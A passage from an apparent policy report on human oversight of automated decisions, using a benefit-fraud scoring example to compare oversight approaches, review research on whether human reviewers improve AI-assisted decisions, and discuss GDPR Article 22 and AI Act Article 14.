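Sigfrids and colleagues would add the perspectives of communities and society as a whole to that of the user, and involve citizens in decisions about AI. They describe vTaiwan, a public consultation process that began in 2014 and uses online tools to bring citizens and the government together to discuss digital legislation. By 2018, participants had discussed 26 national issues, more than 80 per cent of which had led to decisive government action. In Iceland, by contrast, a draft constitution that citizens helped write online in 2011 did not become law. The comparison suggests that participation needs a link to an institution that can act on the result.

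The complaint about users applies less to the 2019 guidelines than to the term "human-centric", since the expert group included a requirement on society and the environment and recommended consulting stakeholders. A minimum of rights is still essential when citizens take part, because a majority may favour harsher checks. Participation also takes time, which a single parent with two jobs does not have. If the agency holds meetings on weekday mornings and does not pay people to attend, it will mostly hear from people who work for organisations.

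Some philosophical critics reject the idea of putting "the human" at the centre. They draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued in *The Order of Things* (1966) that "man", as an object of knowledge, is a fairly recent invention. In their view, definitions of what is truly human have often served to exclude people. They also argue that advocates of human-centred AI oppose a position without supporters, since nobody calls their own work "machine-centred". They see a contradiction in using more human control to fight bias, because the bias came from human data and human designers.

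A system can neglect people without anyone favouring machines, however, if its managers judge it by how much money it recovers. The point about bias shows that merely adding a human is poor advice, but an auditor from outside the agency may notice a prejudice that the developer missed. These critics are more persuasive when they argue that the harm comes from sorting people into types, since better explanations and more override buttons still leave the claimant in a risk category. An agency that takes this argument seriously has to be willing to stop scoring people altogether.

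Another objection is that the approach is anthropocentric, meaning that it values other living things too little. In its glossary, the expert group gave human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status", although its definition extends to other living beings. The objection matters little in a benefits office, but an AI system that controls feed, light and temperature on a poultry farm could respect the rights of the farmer, the workers and the customers and still keep the hens in misery. Giving the farmer a stop button, as an interventionist would, helps the hens only if the farmer cares about them. Sigfrids and colleagues suggest that "planet-centricity" may be a better term for future debates.

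### Where the approaches really part

Supporters of the human-centric approach generally want people to be able to override a system, and Herrmann wants organisations to redesign systems that need too much correction. Some authors, such as Xie and Cullen (2025), fall between the approaches. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, they treat oversight as a human ability that schools, professional training and lifelong learning should develop throughout society. This includes the ability to restrain harmful demands that people make of AI, such as a minister's order to find ten per cent more fraud by the summer. They have not yet tested this theoretical proposal. Education might help voters and caseworkers question the minister's order, but claimants would still need to see their scores to object to them.

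The two approaches can judge the same system differently. Suppose an agency's caseworkers catch every unjustified fraud check before the letter goes out, but the agency scores only people who receive housing benefit for fraud risk. An interventionist would find little to criticise, because every error is corrected in time. Someone who takes the human-centric approach would still ask why the agency singles out poor tenants. For an interventionist, the typical failure is a wrong output, whereas on the human-centric view a system can fail even if all its outputs are accurate.

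In the other case, an agency automatically pays a heating supplement to every household that qualifies. Nobody has to apply, and no official approves the payments. From a human-centric point of view, this is an excellent system because it spares people a form and reaches those who would never have applied. A strict interventionist would object that nobody can step in before a payment goes out. Most supporters of either approach would probably accept a phone number for households that the system missed. They disagree about whether a human must be able to act before a decision takes effect. The answer should depend on how much harm a mistake does before it can be corrected. For example, a late supplement does more harm in January, when it may leave a family in the cold, than in July.

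The two approaches also differ on what to do when overseers cannot keep up. An interventionist will first try to give them more time, training or information. On the human-centric view, an impossible supervisory job is evidence that the system is badly designed, and the agency should change the system or do without it.

The two approaches differ most over who should have power. Intervention gives power to an official who acts on the claimant's behalf, which works well if he is conscientious and his managers support him. The human-centric approach, at least in Sigfrids and colleagues' version, gives claimants and citizens a say in whether to have a scoring system and what it should look for. This protects claimants who never meet a conscientious official, but it doesn't let any claimant veto her own fraud check.

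### Two redesigns of the benefit-fraud system

An interventionist would keep the fraud score and redesign the casework around it. The claimant's payments would continue until a caseworker made a decision. The caseworker would have fewer files, see the facts behind each score, and be able to pause a check or ask for a single document. An analyst would read the record of interventions every month and ask the developer to change the system when the same correction kept recurring.

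The human-centric redesign would begin with a meeting of claimants, caseworkers, advice centres and the agency's managers. They might decide that the agency should look for underpayments as well as overpayments, and correct both as readily. The first letter would then tell the claimant about a possible mistake and help her correct it, without treating her as a suspect.

| Question | Interventionist redesign | Human-centric redesign |
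|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Finding likely fraud, as before | Finding underpayments and overpayments, if the people consulted agree |
| Who can change an outcome? | A caseworker, before any payment stops | The claimant, by correcting her record; a caseworker if they disagree |
| Who can change the system? | The agency, based on recorded interventions | The agency, together with a panel that includes claimants |
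| How does anyone check that it works? | Test cases, and records of who intervened and why | Fewer errors in both directions, less hardship, and claimants' own reports |
| What is the main weakness? | A bad purpose survives good supervision | A well-meant design fails in a case nobody foresaw |

Both redesigns cost money. The interventionist one needs more caseworkers for as long as the system runs, and the human-centric one takes longer to set up. Its friendly first letter also gives organised fraudsters time to hide evidence, so the agency would still need a separate procedure for serious cases.

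If the agency has not yet bought a system, it should start with purpose and design, which are much cheaper to change before it signs a contract. If the system is already running, the power to intervene should come first, since it can protect people whose claims arrive next week. The agency would still have to return to purpose afterwards, though it may be tempted not to because good caseworkers will have made the system's faults less visible.

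The redesigns conflict in places. Suppose the claimants' panel decides that any score will single out some group unfairly, and asks the agency to select claims for checks by lottery. The caseworker then has no score to reject. An interventionist would still let him call off the check on the woman in hospital. The panel might refuse, because officials who can excuse people from a lottery may excuse those they like. The agency could let him postpone a check but not cancel it, and let the panel read his reasons with the names removed. The woman would not be asked for documents during her six weeks in hospital, and the panel could see whether he was equally patient with everyone else.

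## Whether human reviewers correct AI decisions: the evidence

Both redesigns of the benefit-fraud system leave a caseworker some power to change an outcome. He can correct wrong decisions but also overturn right ones, so decisions made with him may be more or less accurate than the software's own, and more or less fair. Researchers have tested whether human review improves decisions with judges, social workers, doctors, recruiters and members of the public, and the results vary a good deal.

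### When review adds errors

Suppose the benefits agency asks its caseworkers to review all of the system's decisions, not just those with high scores. Of 10,000 decisions, 500 (5 per cent) are wrong. The caseworkers correct 200 (40 per cent) of these, but they also overturn 285 (3 per cent) of the 9,500 right decisions. The number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 585.

Reviewers left 97 per cent of the right decisions alone. But there were 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so their mistaken changes to the other 3 per cent outnumbered their corrections.

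To put this generally, let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *o* the share of right decisions that they overturn. Out of *N* decisions, the system gets *N·e* wrong. Reviewers remove *N·e·c* of these errors and add *N·*(1 − *e*)*·o* new ones. Review therefore reduces the total only if

*e·c* > (1 − *e*)*·o*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. If the caseworkers still corrected 40 per cent of the wrong decisions, they would have to overturn fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the correct ones to reduce the total number of errors.

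A more accurate system is harder for reviewers to improve. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, reviewers reduce errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. At 1 per cent, they must be more than 99 times as likely. So frequent disagreement with the software does not prove that reviewers are improving its decisions. The caseworkers changed 485 decisions, and 59 per cent of those changes were for the worse.

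Reviewers can do less damage without getting better at spotting errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also apply to oversight, to measure separately how well a person can tell errors from correct statements and how much evidence they want before changing anything. Skill is *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*o*), where *c* is the share of wrong decisions corrected, *o* is the share of right decisions overturned, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The caseworkers' skill is about 1.63. If they demanded stronger evidence and overturned only 1 per cent of the right decisions, they could still correct about 24 per cent of the wrong ones with the same skill, and the total would fall to 474.

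Which decisions reviewers see also matters. If the system could pick out 1,000 doubtful decisions, of which 20 per cent were wrong, caseworkers reviewing only those would see 200 wrong decisions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, likewise concludes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although its experiment did not test the reviewers themselves.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors at the end |
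|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Caseworkers review everything | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Same skill, but they want stronger evidence | 121 | 95 | 474 |
| They review only 1,000 doubtful decisions | 80 | 24 | 444 |

These totals give equal weight to all errors. If leaving an error in place does more than 1.43 times as much harm as creating a new one, the caseworkers who review everything reduce the harm even though they increase the number of errors. An agency therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can say whether its reviewers help.

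### Green's review of 41 policies

Legislators have mostly assumed that review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world with the research on how people use algorithms. Twenty of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven, including the expert group's 2019 guidelines, call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

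Green found weaknesses in all three approaches. An organisation can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on them. A right to human review afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know they can ask for a review. Discretion does not help much if officials use it badly, and Green reports that people tend to reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice.

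The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, but Green identified three things an overseer should have under these policies: authority to disagree with the system, an understanding of it, and independence from its advice. In the studies Green reviewed, people with authority to disagree often made harmful changes, explanations did not reliably help people spot mistakes, and people kept relying on the system even after training.

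Green also found a contradiction in the reasoning behind such policies. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

Green's criticism, like Koulu's, mostly leaves out oversight "on the loop" and "in command", because Green defined human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a result. Green also cited an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used a child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors.

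### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Green assessed the research qualitatively. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, calculated averages from 370 results in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the caseworker does.

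The measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of results, which makes different tasks comparable. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

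One experiment used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent correct | 73 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Pictures of birds | 81 per cent correct | 73 per cent | 90 per cent |

With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. With the birds, the error rate fell from the AI's 27 per cent to 10 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This is a problem for anyone who buys a system because it outperforms the staff and then relies on the same staff to correct it.

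*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a second analysis by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, chose which to include and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results included the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation.

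The automated method may have introduced errors. A second agent, from a different model family, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text reviews it checked, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it examined. The results also varied too much between experiments for either average to predict what would happen in a particular benefits office.

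The right comparison depends on what the office does now. If caseworkers choose claims unaided, the evidence suggests that software will usually help them. If the software is already in place, adding caseworkers is likely to help only where they are more accurate than the software.

### A child-protection trial in which people helped

The best evidence for human judgement comes from child protection. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied 4,681 children in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care, but they were free to ignore it. They consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of their decisions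 on those families' cases.

Children whose cases came with a score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed since the last report. Notes from the meetings fit this explanation, because teams with the score mentioned custody, siblings and recent events more often.

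The teams had information that the algorithm lacked, such as what the caller had just reported. They also knew that if a colleague had visited a child with a high score a month before, a new visit might achieve little. In the benefits agency, a caseworker gains this kind of advantage by phoning the claimant, but not by looking only at the data behind the score.

The trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. The researchers instead estimated how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that the teams with the score probably outperformed it. The evidence for keeping the social workers therefore comes from a model, unlike the evidence for giving them a score, which comes from a randomised comparison.

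### Judges who see risk scores

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on judges, mostly in the United States, who see a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. Grimon and Mills point out that one of the main analyses of the trial evaluated only one judge, so the evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests.

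A further analysis compared the tool's recommendations with unaided human decisions. The tool alone would have misclassified more defendants and imposed cash bail too readily. In this setting, keeping a human in charge protected defendants from the tool's worse decisions, even though the tool did not noticeably improve human decisions.

A better algorithm can outperform judges. Kleinberg and colleagues trained one on past bail cases, simulated its use, and estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge.

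Individual judges also differ in how well they override an algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, some who departed from the algorithm's advice did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. An agency that knows only how often its reviewers overturn decisions on average cannot tell these two kinds of reviewer apart.

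### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. A caseworker who never looks for fraud among low scores risks this error. In an error of commission, a person follows advice that other evidence contradicts, as when a caseworker approves a fraud check even though a payslip explains what the system flagged.

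The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Green reports that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

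Judges seem less likely to defer too readily to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that they rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. Judges routinely hear advice that they are free to reject, which may explain the difference. Reluctance to follow software even when it performs better, which psychologists call "algorithm aversion", also does harm because reviewers reject good advice.

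These findings are compatible, because the same reviewer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In the rule above, automation bias lowers *c*, the share of errors that reviewers correct, while algorithm aversion raises *o*, the share of right decisions they overturn. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical may only replace automation bias with algorithm aversion, unless they also get better at recognising which scores are wrong.

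### Do reviewers make decisions fairer?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment at length, and a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the main figures.

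First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to stand in for work performance, and played a game in which they decided how much money to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict how well an applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version did not. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

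The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences also affected their choices, about equally in all three groups.

Yet the professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following it. They rejected much of its useful advice, but its bias still influenced them enough to turn a preference for women into discrimination against women. Their choices were probably less skewed than the generic AI's own because they followed it so loosely, but the researchers compared fairness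 only between groups of professionals, not with the AI. The task in the study was also adding up numbers, which is a poor substitute for a real job.

In interviews, 13 of the participants gave some of their reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also lacked feedback on how their choices had turned out.

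*BiasLab* (2026) describes another hiring experiment, in which people relied far more on AI. Those who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, whereas people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

Reviewers can also introduce unfairness by overriding selectively, following advice for some people and rejecting it for others. Kentucky introduced a risk tool so that fewer defendants would wait for trial in jail. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges overrode its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the number of releases did not rise. In the child-protection trial, by contrast, teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, apparently without leaving them in greater danger.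 But Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

Fairness is also harder to measure than accuracy, because people disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that invites three of ten female candidates and four of ten male candidates to an interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which may fall below the developer's own standard, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer or a supervisor will often have to judge whether this is unfair. If an agency has not decided beforehand what counts as unfair, it cannot tell afterwards whether its reviewers made the system's decisions fairer or less fair.

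### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and machines interact, and three about how people behave.

| Assumption | Example from the EDPS |
|---|---|
| The system will work under the expected conditions | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
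| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when the AI was wrong |
| Decisions are not automated if a human supervises | Police in Durham often followed a tool's reoffending scores |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam algorithm could not change how the regulator used it |
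| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system |
| Overseers have suitable means to override | Staff in Polish job centres lacked time, training and guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Doctors often could not challenge unsafe suggestions from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
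| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a domestic violence risk tool |
| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was not watching the road |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Targets led Australian welfare staff to process debt notices without proper review |

Most of the examples are failures, so they show how oversight can go wrong but not how often it does. Some have little to do with reviewing individual decisions; the exam algorithm's advisers, for instance, had nothing to approve or reject. The list is most useful to organisations deciding which of their own assumptions to test.

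### Workload, explanations and training

The Polish and Australian cases are closest to the benefit-fraud case. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers could change a category, but they had too many clients, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had declared, and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy.

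Neither case separates the effect of workload from the effects of weak training or pressure from managers, so the agency cannot use either to determine how many files are too many. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for the kind of judgement they have to make. Confirming that a photograph shows a driver takes less time than deciding whether the driver broke the law.

Studies differ on the effects of explaining AI advice. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more harm when they came with simple explanations. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, while *AutoAnalysis* found that AI assistance improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when it included explanations. An explanation can make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right. This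 helps people when the AI is usually more accurate than they are, but it does not help a reviewer find the AI's mistakes.

Training also has uneven effects. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output, and Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training and of confidence scores as inconsistent. Crafa and Scantamburlo tried a different kind of training in a company, a research workshop and a university course (*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, 2025). Participants wrote down the risks of an AI application, read them aloud to one another and recommended ways to reduce them. This may improve people's moral judgement, but spotting risks in a described scenario is a different task from finding a wrong score among many files.

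Green finds more promise in having reviewers form their own view before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which has improved results in some experiments.

### What accuracy leaves out

Nearly all these studies count measurable outcomes, such as new arrests, hospital admissions or correctly classified birds. Even these measures are imperfect. For example, arrest records depend on where police patrol, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released.

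One argument for oversight is that it gives the claimant an official who will listen to her, whether or not it improves accuracy. The experiments do not test this argument. Green criticises oversight policies but accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Researchers could test whether claimants are more willing to accept the result if they speak to a caseworker, but whether the agency owes them that conversation is a moral and legal question.

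In the worked example, however, the caseworkers added 85 wrong decisions, and the people affected may not think that a fair hearing for everyone justified those errors. The argument also does not support reviews in which a caseworker approves a score without speaking to the claimant, because they give her no hearing. An agency that values the hearing could let caseworkers gather the claimant's side but require stronger evidence before they change a decision.

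### Will the results hold for newer models?

Most of the systems in these studies are weaker than those now available. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools in use still rely on traditional statistical formulas. *AutoAnalysis* found a similar pattern with generative AI, but it includes only peer-reviewed experiments. These take time to publish, and new models come out every few months.

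Under this rule, reviewers should find it harder to help if newer models make fewer mistakes. At an error rate of 1 per cent, caseworkers who still corrected 40 per cent of errors could overturn no more than about four in every thousand right decisions without doing more harm than good. They would also see so few errors that they might stop looking for them.

Newer models can also help the reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a court should rule against a defendant who has not responded. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided reviewers and spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. This comparison does not show whether the assistant would have done better alone. If the benefits agency used one model to score claims and a similar one to help caseworkers check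 the scores, both might make the same mistakes.

The agency could find out by testing its own caseworkers. It would add claims whose correct answers it already knew to their ordinary files, give some of them a deliberately wrong score, and count how many errors the caseworkers corrected and how many right decisions they overturned. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

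## What each approach implies for regulation

A benefits agency could add test cases to its caseworkers' files to check whether they catch wrong scores, but a voluntary guideline cannot require this. A legislator who preferred the interventionist approach would require the agency to give someone the power to intervene, and might give claimants a right to ask for that person. A legislator who preferred the human-centric approach would regulate which systems an agency may use and what it must establish before it starts using one. EU law now includes some rules of both kinds.

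### Can principles work without law?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, did not think the 2019 guidelines could substitute for binding rules. In slides for a European Parliament panel that March, Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics-washing" as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He also complained that the guidelines no longer contained any "red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable whatever their benefits.

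Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining red lines and held several workshops. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification through facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final text refers to concerns, and to tensions that an organisation should weigh and document.

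Metzinger's account may be one-sided, since he had lost an argument, but Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told the reporters much the same. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the result as a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group. Pressure also came from two ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, which the group then cut to a footnote. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but also "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague".

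Even a text with red lines might have changed little. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that its culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and saw a short version of the code. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code chose to write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not.

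The experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement about ethics, so it does not show that ethics makes no difference. With groups of this size, a modest effect could also have gone unnoticed, and several earlier studies in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices. Another result may matter more for regulation. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software. They may have differed from the others in other ways, but they knew that such a choice had cost Volkswagen billions of dollars, whereas a list of principles carries no such consequences.

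### The red lines that became law

Defenders can reply that the guidelines prepared the ground for legislation, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act supports this. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names the 2019 guidelines, lists all seven requirements and says that they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct under the Act. Recital 7, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the Act's rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. The Commission's 2021 proposal used only five of the requirements, so Recital 27 restores the two that the Commission had considered too vague. But recitals only help courts to interpret a law, and Recital 27 calls the seven principles non-binding.

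The fate of the red lines is better evidence. The table compares the four examples from Metzinger and Bergmann's list with the AI Act.

| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing; it excludes military systems and scientific research |
| Scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated disadvantages |
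| Automatic identification through facial recognition | Bans live use by the police in public places, with exceptions, and the untargeted collection of faces from the internet |
| AI systems in disguise | Requires disclosure in many cases but has no general ban |

Legislators thus took up much of what the expert group had dropped, in a form that binds companies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that an EU regulation applies directly to private companies as well as governments, without national laws to implement it. The Act also covers developers and deployers outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. A company therefore cannot escape the Act simply by moving to a country with lower standards, a practice Metzinger calls "ethics shopping" in his slides.

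The reply does not fully answer the criticism that the guidelines delayed regulation. The first prohibitions applied from February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines appeared, and the main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some of that time went into ordinary lawmaking. The guidelines may have both made the process possible, by giving legislators a vocabulary, and slowed it down, by letting companies argue for waiting for the pilot's results. Either effect would be hard to prove.

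### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

The interventionist approach was part of EU law before the expert group met. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
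- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, the article leaves the choice of safeguards to that law. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring among the things a law may authorise, so a parliament could let the benefits agency's software order fraud checks without human involvement. The claimant's access to a caseworker would then depend on the safeguards in that law, though the preamble says they should include human intervention.

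The word "solely" makes Article 22 easy to evade with a token signature. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman known as OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it gave her only her score and an outline of its method. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

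The court held that "decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. It also affected OQ significantly, because the referring German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court said, there would be a gap in legal protection, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

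The ruling makes the caseworker's record important to the claimant. If he approves 97 of every 100 high scores after five minutes with each file, she can argue that the score determines the outcome and he only confirms it. Her argument is much weaker if he rejects a third of them after phoning the claimants. She would also have to show that a fraud check affects her as seriously as being refused a loan, which is easier if her payments stop during the check. The ruling concerned two separate organisations, and a court might reason differently about an agency that runs the software itself. But employing the person who follows the score is hardly a reason to treat the agency more leniently.

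If this argument succeeded, the agency could continue the scoring, but it would need either a law that authorises automated decisions or a caseworker who really decides. Article 22 can therefore lead an agency to improve human review, but it does not require the review to improve the decisions.

The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in November 2025 as part of wider changes to EU data law. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also describes a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would matter more to bank customers than to benefit claimants, because public agencies usually rely on a law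 rather than a contract.

The proposal may not be adopted in this form. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the structural changes to Article 22. The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

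### What Article 14 requires

Unlike Article 22, which concerns the decision, Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the AI system itself. It applies to high-risk systems, and its duties fall mainly on the developer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, contains five paragraphs.

The first paragraph requires developers to design a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The design must include suitable tools for interacting with the system, so a developer who provides only a score, with no way to reject it, would probably not comply.

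Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore required in addition to accurate data and testing, and a developer should not treat the caseworker as a substitute for either. The developer also has to consider both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

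According to the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the developer could build in a button that pauses a fraud check, or instruct the agency using the system to have two caseworkers review every check on a disabled claimant.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

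| Ability in Article 14 | Example from the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect faults | The caseworker knows that the system often misreads a single large deposit |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen shows him how many high scores turn out to be unfounded |
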